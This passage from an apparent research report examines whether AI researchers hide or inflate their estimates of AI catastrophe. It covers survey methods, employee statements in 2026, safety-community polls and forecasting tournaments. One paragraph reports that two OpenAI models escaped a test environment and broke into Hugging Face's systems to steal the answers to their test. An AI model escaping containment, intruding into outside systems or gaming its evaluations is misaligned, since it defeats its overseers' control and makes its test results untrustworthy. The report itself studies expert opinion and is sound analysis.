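Survey researchers also sometimes ask about colleagues' opinions to infer the respondent's own. An engineer who would not admit to thinking that her employer's work is dangerous may be willing to say that 40% of her team think so. If people project their own views onto others, her guess gives some information about what she believes, and it cannot get her into trouble. She may also have heard colleagues speak frankly in private, in which case her guess is useful evidence of what they believe.

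Some evidence supports this. On three of the metasurvey's four statements about AGI and major risks, the average guess was within two points of the actual figure. A later survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), had experts predict their peers' median estimate of the share of citizens who would believe in digital minds (computer systems with minds of their own) ten years after the first one existed. Experts in AI research and policy predicted 53.9%, and the actual median was 57.5%. The other three groups of experts were also low, by between four and eight points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This seems to be the closest successor to the metasurvey, but it concerns a forecast about the public that hardly anyone would have a reason to hide.

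Other evidence counts against the practice. One reader's written predictions for a survey of AI safety researchers, discussed in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, were substantially too low. More importantly, the average guess across all 32 statements in the metasurvey missed the true figure by about 12 points, while Blair and colleagues found that sensitivity bias is typically under 10 points. A survey team that replaced direct answers with guesses about colleagues would often introduce a larger error than the one it removed.

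The arithmetic of projection makes things worse. Suppose each guess is a weighted average of two things: what the respondent infers from public talk, *r*, and her own view, which counts as 100 if she agrees and 0 if she doesn't. If her own view has weight *w*, the average guess is

P = (1 − w)r + wπ\*,

where π\* is the true share who privately agree. Let P be 40, *w* be 0.2 and *r* be 30. Then π\* = (40 − 24) / 0.2 = 80, so four-fifths of the field privately agree. If *r* is really 35, π\* falls to 60. An error of five points about what people infer from public talk changes the answer by twenty, and nobody knows *r* or *w* with anything like that precision.

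The method also works worst when people hide their views, which is when a survey team would most want it. If worried researchers keep quiet, their colleagues hear little worry and guess low. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) shows this with groups of AI agents whose private views the experimenters knew. In each group, 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy, but many went along with it in discussion. When the opponents privately estimated what share of the others opposed it, the average estimate was 66% for agents running on GPT-4o-mini and 49% for those running on GPT-4o, which conformed more. Using these estimates to measure opposition would have missed much of it. Language models are poor evidence of how much human researchers conform, but the same problem would arise with people.

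It would be better to ask what respondents have witnessed, for example whether a colleague has ever told them in private that the risk is much higher than he says in public. This would at least collect observations instead of guesses about a whole field. It would not give a percentage, because one indiscreet manager with twenty confidants could produce twenty positive answers. So questions about colleagues are good for measuring what people believe about their colleagues, and poor for finding out what they believe themselves. (The Bayesian truth serum combines the two kinds of answer in another way.)

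### What a repeat in 2027 could show

The metasurvey is worth repeating, this time with AI researchers in general, because the public statements of 2026 could change what researchers think their colleagues believe, even if they change nobody's own opinion. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders also called for a more moderate pace.

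Suppose that agreement with the catastrophe statement has risen from 36% to 50% by 2027. If researchers' average guess at that figure has also risen to about 50%, opinion has shifted and researchers have noticed. If the average guess is still 37%, worry has spread without researchers realising it, and publishing the result might lead more of them to speak. The average guess might instead have jumped to 70%, because researchers took the signatories to be typical. Sceptics would then overestimate how many of their colleagues disagree with them, and they, rather than the worried researchers, might start to keep quiet.

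A statement about slowing down would be worth adding. If the majority Sandle reported for slowing or stopping is real, but its members believe only a quarter of their colleagues agree, many of them may think a slowdown is hopeless when it already has the support it needs. The team should also ask academics and company staff to guess each other's views as well as their own group's, since the signatories all worked at companies and most of the 2022 respondents did not.

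For a fair comparison with 2022, the team would have to survey ACL authors again and keep the old wording for some of them. The others could give a probability of catastrophe and guess the exact percentage of colleagues who share a view, because the old ranges would not show a guess moving from 22% to 38%. Asking respondents whether they would give the same answer under their own names would help show whether they had become more worried or more willing to say so, though it would not detect those who still hide their views from the survey team.

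## Staff of AI companies and the public statements of 2026

Employees of frontier AI companies work with models that outsiders have not seen, but they have reasons to hold back their views. Between July and November 2026, many of them spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, mostly under their own names and while still employed. It is hard to tell why they spoke then or whether their silent colleagues agree with them.

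### From a cautious letter to a resignation

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the letter, 1,171 employees warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

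Signing probably took little courage, because many employees were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But some of the 76 personal comments on the letter's website go well beyond the text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, called the race deadly and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

John Schulman signed partly to help establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone in a group knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose a thousand engineers each think that the race may need slowing, but assume that hardly anyone agrees. If they answered a private poll, only the pollster would learn how many agreed until someone published the results. With a public list of names, all of them can see who agrees and that the others have read the list too. But the list creates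 common knowledge only of what people signed, which in this case was that the world may need the option to buy time. It didn't show whether the typical signatory put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 40%.

Company staff became much blunter in September. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on the 3rd. Three days later, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

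On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon posted about executives' private fears, and 83 minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). VandeHei and Allen report that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

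Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collects further replies. Anna Wang of Anthropic said the worry was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to find a safe path. Drake Thomas of Anthropic insisted that he and his colleagues were frightened and were not doing marketing. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Of these seven people, five still worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, while Coxon and Turner had left their companies.

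The five were frank about the danger but gentler about their employers. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Former employees were harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Staff at these companies may be willing to say that catastrophe is likely but reluctant to say that their employer is making it more likely. But the people who stay may also think better of their employer, and seven people are too few to show which explanation is right.

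Marks's remark about seniority also needs care. Nolan notes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Suppose that 80% of early employees were worried when they joined but only 30% of later ones were. If early employees now hold most of the senior posts, senior staff will be more worried on average, even if nobody has learned anything alarming since being hired.

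### Contracts, press offices and the law

OpenAI used to restrict what employees could say after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company expected departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's equity, and released most former employees from the promise. Under the earlier terms, a researcher who left in 2022 and said nothing about risk for two years may have stayed quiet because she had nothing to say or because she could have lost much of her savings.

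In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later Gao and Wolfe made much more alarming statements under their own names while working at OpenAI. Speaking out seems to have become less risky for employees, but the comparison is imperfect because the 2024 signatories were criticising how their companies treated critics, while Gao and Wolfe were describing a danger that OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges.

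The 2024 signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas much of what worried them was legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, closed part of that gap by forbidding developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and reports they make to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. The act counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, which is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk as this report defines it.

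The act would probably not have protected Coxon if he had tried to keep his job, both because he worked on pretraining and because he published his warning on social media. It also may not protect an employee who tells a journalist that she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, because a general estimate isn't a report of a specific danger.

Companies can also influence what staff publish without forbidding anything. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a funder of AI safety work to Anthropic. He discloses that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing, and says that he speaks only for himself. Readers cannot know whether he would have written more without that review. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working there in 2022 and 2023. He says he favoured emotionally intense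 moments partly because sharing them would not breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore get a skewed selection of what insiders know, even when insiders write candidly.

### Promising to act only if others do

Dismissal could also threaten some employees' immigration status. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who is dismissed has 60 days to find a new sponsor, as noted in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, two months before the letter. The writer suspects that many researchers continue with work that worries them partly because they feel powerless to change its course alone, and suggests a conditional pledge as a remedy.

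Under the proposed pledge, each employee would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier company made the same promise. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep all names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, a website would show a running total for each company under a code letter, such as 27 at company A and 98 at company B. The proposer left *K* and *N* open and wanted to begin with a survey of whether staff would accept any version of the pledge.

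The ten worried colleagues in the account of Kuran's cascade show why this might work. In the version that stalled, one colleague spoke and nobody followed, because the next two would each lose 8 points by staying silent but 9 by speaking. Suppose the colleagues can instead promise in secret to speak if at least three of them sign. With two companions, each signatory would lose 8 points by speaking, while the three keenest colleagues would lose 10, 8 and 8 by staying silent. All three sign and speak together, so nobody has to go first. The next colleague would then lose 7 points whether he spoke or stayed silent, so he speaks too, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have spoken.

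The actual proposal is much more demanding, because signatories would have to stop work as well as speak. The proposer's list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff may face consequences from their government, and too few signatures at either would block the whole pledge. Secrecy is also imperfect, because the proposer knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A leak before the pledge took effect would expose people as willing to walk out without the protection of numbers. One commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little.

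The totals would also be a poor measure of belief. A safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% might refuse to sign because she thinks her own work is reducing the risk, while an engineer who puts it at 1% might sign to protect people's jobs. The proposer argues that a failed pledge would still be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave regulation to the industry. That seems right, but a failed pledge would not show that researchers are unworried.

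### What staff said before September

The best evidence of what company researchers thought before 2026 comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They promised anonymity to their 25 interviewees: seven people at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, a concern similar to the one the July signatories expressed a year later.

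All the researchers from frontier companies reported regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself. One said that leaders raised concerns about it unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and often had not considered it much. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

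This is better evidence of stigma in universities than the second-hand remarks that followed the AI Impacts survey, but it is still weak. The student described a risk but did not report having kept quiet. The most striking remark, that academics can't talk about the subject without losing funding, came from a company researcher, who may know universities well but was explaining why other people are silent.

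Silence may explain little of the difference in opinion. Some interviewees said that people who already expect rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. One said that company staff had seen progress refute earlier objections. More sceptical interviewees thought that companies have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors. The AI Impacts survey found no such divide over catastrophe, but it covered industry as a whole. The interviews compared academics with frontier company staff and mainly concerned one route to catastrophe.

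The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 through other interviewees or through contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's Claude model to classify participants' positions on several questions. The interviews are good evidence that company staff were discussing these dangers in 2025, but they can't show what share of staff were worried or how high anyone put the chance of extinction.

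Anthropic has a much larger sample of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's employees with US adults. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Some 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

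Because Anthropic was asking its own staff about its own product, employees could guess which answer would please the company, and some may have doubted that their replies were private. But a difference of 52 percentage points is far larger than the sensitivity bias that Blair and colleagues usually found, so most of the employees probably meant what they said. The number of respondents was about a quarter of Anthropic's headcount in November, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

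The bigger limitation is that the main findings of Sacher and colleagues concern capabilities and jobs rather than catastrophic risk. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may welcome it. The survey took place in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), so a question about extinction would have recorded what over a thousand employees were willing to say just before Coxon resigned.

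### Why so many spoke at once

Four explanations could account for the burst of statements in September, and several may be true at once. Each implies something different about records from before the summer, the timing of the statements, and the colleagues who said nothing.

| Explanation | Earlier private records | Timing of statements | Silent colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fears became safe to voice | As worried as the statements | Soon after other people's statements | Often just as worried |
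| Recent events changed minds | Less worried than the statements | Soon after new models and incidents | More worried than they used to be |
| The most worried people spoke | Speakers more worried than colleagues | Whenever something prompts them | Less worried than the speakers |
| Companies gain from alarm | Less worried than the statements | Near launches, share sales and new bills | Less worried than the speakers |

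The few earlier records suggest that much of the worry is old. Vendrov, who joined Anthropic when about forty people worked in its office, remembers someone saying at lunch that everyone was there because they were worried about existential risk. Kuran would warn that people writing in October 2026, as Vendrov was, may backdate their opinions, but the interviews from 2025 don't have that problem.

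Yet the same records show that people expressed worry freely at work, and Anthropic's founders had voiced it in public for years. If a taboo broke in September, it was a narrow one: staff may have been reluctant to give the public a number, or to admit that their company had no adequate plan. Hubinger's reply, 83 minutes after Coxon's post, is consistent with this. He is unlikely to have formed his estimate in that time, so the post probably changed what he was willing to say rather than what he believed.

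There is also good evidence that events changed minds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, said in a comment on the July letter that recent progress had been a shock even after three years of testing what AI can do. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of company insiders over several months and found them increasingly worried.

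The timing cannot separate these two explanations, because on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Everyone who spoke after Coxon also spoke after a striking advance in AI.

People can also change their minds about when a catastrophe might come without changing how likely they think it is overall. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who has long taken AI risk seriously, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Suppose that in 2023 a researcher put the chance of catastrophe this century at 20%, including 4% within ten years. If she now expects powerful AI sooner, her ten-year figure might rise to 10% while her figure for the century stays at 20%. Her century figure alone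 would suggest that a public warning from her voiced an old fear, even though events had changed her mind about the next ten years. An old email that gives "20%" without a time period would not be enough to tell whether she had changed her mind.

The speakers are almost certainly more worried than the average employee, but nobody knows by how much. Four of those who spoke in September were current employees of Anthropic. If 5% of a staff of 5,000 were gravely worried, about one in 60 of them spoke, and if 80% were, one in 1,000 did. Either rate of speaking out is believable, so the number of speakers is almost no evidence of how worried the rest are. Even the 1,171 July signatories, who came from several companies, equal less than a quarter of Anthropic's staff. Wang and Marks vouched for their colleagues' concern, but the NLP metasurvey showed that researchers can badly misjudge their colleagues.

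Some silent employees may be hiding a lack of worry. When Vendrov's colleague said that everyone was there because of existential risk, a teammate answered that some people just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. In such a workplace, an unworried engineer may have more reason to keep quiet than a worried one. This would be preference falsification in the opposite direction from the kind Coxon described, and both kinds could exist at the same company.

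The timing is also compatible with the publicity objection, critics' claim that the companies raise the alarm for their own gain. Pachocki's warning came three days after OpenAI launched Astra, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so that warning is weak evidence of either sincere fear or a bid for publicity.

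Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Those efforts are a good reason to doubt that OpenAI wants such audits, but a poor reason to doubt that its researchers are afraid, since a company can oppose audits even if its researchers fear a catastrophe.

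A company can also profit from fears that its employees sincerely hold, which may be why it tolerates their statements. Publicity is a much weaker explanation of why the employees spoke. Coxon called his former employers irresponsible, and two months before the share sale Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for its hardest safety problem. Neither statement would obviously raise a share price. VandeHei and Allen answer the critics by citing their own conversations with insiders, but insiders still have an audience when they talk privately to reporters.

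Thomas wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Nobody could accept the offer, so he risked none of his equity by making it. Now that Anthropic is public, employees' decisions about their shares may reveal more about their beliefs, as bankers' own house purchases did before 2008.

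## The AI safety community and pressure toward higher estimates

In the AI safety community, the suspected pressure is to sound more worried, and the community's latest estimates are high. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on preventing human extinction, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, the same as the median among published AI authors, to 95%.

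Part of this gap comes from the question, which didn't name AI as the cause and so also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It also left "disempowerment" undefined, so two people who expected the same future could have entered very different numbers. One respondent put extinction below 10%, but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment and that this might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive.

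### Who came, who consented and what they had read

People who think the risk is tiny rarely work on it, and the summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who take it seriously. That makes 25% a poor guide to AI researchers in general. It is harder to say whether the figure is too high or too low for the safety community.

In the comments on the results, one critic complained of an echo chamber, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then announced that leaders of the field agreed. The critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five other groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in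 AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented. More academics would probably have lowered the median, while more people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised it.

The survey's author accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought the critic overstated the effect of reading the memos. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before they read any. The critic was mainly objecting to a different result, that 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI. The memos could have raised or lowered the 25% figure, because some argued that alignment might be solvable and others that current models are already meaningfully misaligned. Comparing early answers with late ones would show whether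 reading the memos affected the results.

The need for consent to publication could also have pushed the figure in either direction. Someone at an AI company who puts the risk at 80% might refuse, and so might someone who puts it at 1% and feels out of place at the summit. Suppose twenty more attendees answered but refused publication. If all twenty gave less than 25%, the overall median would still be at least 14%, because three-quarters of the published answers were at or above that figure. If all twenty gave more than 25%, the median could rise towards 50%. Refusals on that scale could change the headline figure considerably but could not bring it down to 5%.

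### Do people give lower numbers under their own names?

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a survey that prompted an argument about pressure toward higher estimates. He wrote to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because of a lack of technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%.

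These figures were higher than most earlier estimates, many of which came from individuals writing under their own names. Bensinger suspected that people give lower estimates when their names are attached. He argued that researchers sound like sober scientists if they call the risk small but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets if they call it large. They may also worry that a high number will start a panic or encourage a race.

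After two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high numbers, one commenter noticed having given them unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive soon. The same commenter also felt uneasy about entering 65% in a 2020 survey where reputable colleagues would probably say 10%, but entered it anyway. These are one person's recollections, and the conversations were about when AI would arrive rather than whether it would be catastrophic. But the commenter describes changing a number to suit an audience, which most testimony about stigma does not.

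Another commenter objected that if anonymity makes people more willing to give high estimates, earlier anonymous surveys should have found them too. Three such surveys had produced lower figures. In one, which reached a similar population, the 75 respondents gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. That survey's question should have produced a higher figure than Bensinger's because it included deliberate misuse.

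The two surveys differed in other ways, though. MIRI staff, whose median estimate in Bensinger's survey was 70%, made up 5 of the 27 people who gave him an affiliation but only 1 of 43 in the other survey. The other team also had people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger could see respondents' names before he removed them, and many respondents knew that he considered the risk high. He acknowledged that some might have wanted to please him, so his survey may have added one pressure while relieving another.

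A member of the safety community who privately believes the risk is 20% may have reason to tell a journalist 10% and a colleague 40%. But first-hand accounts of giving colleagues a higher estimate than one believes are hard to find. People may be less willing to admit to this than to giving journalists a lower one, or it may be rare.

### How worried does the community think it is?

People can only feel pressure to match their colleagues' worry if they think their colleagues are worried. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports two surveys from 2024, one of about 125 alignment researchers and one of about 250 effective altruists (EAs). Respondents said how far they agreed with various statements, then predicted how their own community would respond. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through forum posts and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

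The effective altruists and the alignment researchers both thought their community was more alarmed than its members' answers showed. The effective altruists predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for AI and other existential risks as promising causes to work on, but the actual average was 3.84. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but predicted that their colleagues generally did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

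People exaggerating their worry in conversation could produce this impression, but so could a few prominent pessimists. General ignorance of their colleagues' views is a less likely explanation for the alignment researchers, because they predicted very accurately how promising their colleagues found different research directions. Over 60% of them also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they were not secretly unworried. AE Studio did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so its surveys cannot show whether anyone inflated one.

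The effective altruist result is also disputed. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with much larger samples of the movement wrote that AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among more than 500 people working at effective altruist organisations, and that more engaged members gave AI risk higher priority than less engaged ones. AE Studio answered that its sample was highly engaged and that it had asked which causes were promising, not how to divide resources. The larger samples seem the better guide to the movement. If so, AE Studio's respondents may have been right about their fellow effective altruists and only appeared wrong because of who filled in the survey.

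The link between engagement and concern could mean that involvement makes people worried or that worried people get involved. In AE Studio's data, effective altruists with more years in the movement did not differ significantly from newer ones in how promising they thought work on AI risk was. This is weak evidence against a pressure that builds over time. But members who lost interest in AI risk may have left the movement, and the survey could not reach them.

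### Deference, status and funding

Deference can raise a community's estimates even when everyone reports what they believe. Suppose that a respected researcher puts the risk at 40%, and that nine colleagues would each arrive at 10% by their own reasoning. If each colleague gives equal weight to their own estimate and the respected researcher's, they come to believe the risk is 25%. The average of all ten estimates is then 26.5%, compared with 13% without deference. A newcomer who asks all ten may mistake their answers for independent estimates. A list experiment would not detect this effect, because the nine believe the estimates they report.

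Some members think deference is a problem. In written comments to AE Studio, alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thought leaders. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, who spoke to safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024, asked them to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. But deference raises estimates only when the people deferred to are more worried than those who defer. If the respected researcher in the example had said 1%, the nine would have reported 5.5%.

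One commenter on a forecasting study made a blunter argument, claiming that the job security and social standing of AI risk experts depend entirely on the risk being high. Another replied that the same reasoning would show that AI developers play the risk down, and that it could just as easily discredit experts on nuclear war or climate change. A third doubted that the experts' job security depends on the risk being high, because people with AI safety experience are in demand. There was likewise broad agreement in the memos at the 2026 summit that the field was short of talent rather than funding.

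Another reason to doubt that money explains the gap between 5% and 25% is that a 5% chance of human extinction would already justify a great deal of research. A safety researcher whose estimate fell from 25% to 5% would not have to give up her grant, but if it fell to 0.01%, she might well lose the grant and some friends. Financial pressure should therefore mostly discourage extremely low estimates. No one at the summit gave an answer below 5%, which is consistent with this, but people who put the risk at 0.01% would also have little reason to attend.

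The usual reply is that people join because they are already worried, and this could easily account for the whole difference. If 40% of the roughly 20,000 authors whom AI Impacts tried to reach give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, that is 8,000 people, and even a pessimistic estimate of 18% gives 3,600. The summit could have filled its places many times over with people who had reached high estimates on their own.

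### Four months of argument

A long argument with outsiders might reveal whether worried experts hold their views mainly out of loyalty. The Forecasting Research Institute organized such an argument from June to October 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts on existential risks, and half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others and by predicting one another's forecasts (reciprocal scoring).

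Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | 3% | 0.38% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. They also found that people who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Bensinger had made the same mistake. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance that failure to solve technical safety problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, but the closest figure in his survey was 58%.

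The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with eleven concerned participants and eleven sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

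Sincere people could easily have ended up this far apart. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and few arguments are nearly that strong. Both groups did move a little, with the concerned group cutting its odds of catastrophe by a quarter and the sceptics raising theirs by a fifth. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the gap. They started from different assumptions, as the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does in their view, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

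Group loyalty would have produced much the same result. A concerned expert who announced a new estimate of 1% would have been publicly deserting her side, as would a sceptic who announced 20%. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant in the tournament wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Others blamed the format, which relied on written comments and slow replies. Another participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that colleagues treated a well-known estimate of 10% as the extreme position and did not want to seem even crazier, which would have pushed worried people's estimates down.

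In the 2023 project, one question that would strongly affect both groups' estimates was whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that people would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than that they would simply conform, but it had no way to tell which explanation was right.

Selection also affected who took part in these studies. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project, and other effective altruists suggested that project's concerned participants.

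The experts underestimated AI progress on four tests of mathematics and language, which is some evidence that they had not talked themselves into alarm. If they had, they should have expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI reached. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more, giving those results 9.7%. But across the 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk. Someone can also judge the speed of AI progress well and still exaggerate how dangerous it is.

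### Separating selection from pressure

Asking people for estimates before and after they join the community would be a better test if, the second time, they gave one figure in strict confidence and another under their own names. If only one process were at work, the results should look like this:

| Process | Before joining | Later, in confidence | Later, by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people join | Already high | Unchanged | Same as in confidence |
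| Colleagues change their minds | Lower | Higher than before | Same as in confidence |
| Members feel they must sound worried | Lower | Unchanged | Higher than in confidence |

Estimates given under respondents' names would have to go to colleagues rather than the press, since a public audience may push them down. People who considered joining the AI safety community but did not should answer as well, because new AI models could raise everyone's estimates during the same period. The survey team could separate the effect of good arguments from that of deference by asking each respondent for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also takes account of what others think.

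*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes a small step in this direction. An interviewer discussed alignment with AI researchers, then emailed them five or six months later to ask whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A "yes" does not show whether a researcher became more or less worried, and it depends on their memory of what they used to think. Asking for a probability before the first conversation would have avoided both problems.

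## The list experiment and support for Putin

A researcher who gives an estimate in confidence still has to trust the survey team with it. A list experiment requires much less trust, because she never states her answer to the sensitive question. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation and used it to study drug use. Studies of Vladimir Putin's popularity that used the method first seemed to show that Russians were honest with pollsters, but later showed that the method can be badly misleading.

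### How a count hides an answer

Suppose a survey team wants to know how many AI researchers agree with the statement "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction is 10% or more". It divides 1,000 researchers at random into two groups of 500. The control group sees four harmless statements:

- I reviewed papers for a conference in the past year.
- I would rather work on theory than run experiments.
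- I think AI conferences should accept fewer papers.
- I have worked in more than one country.

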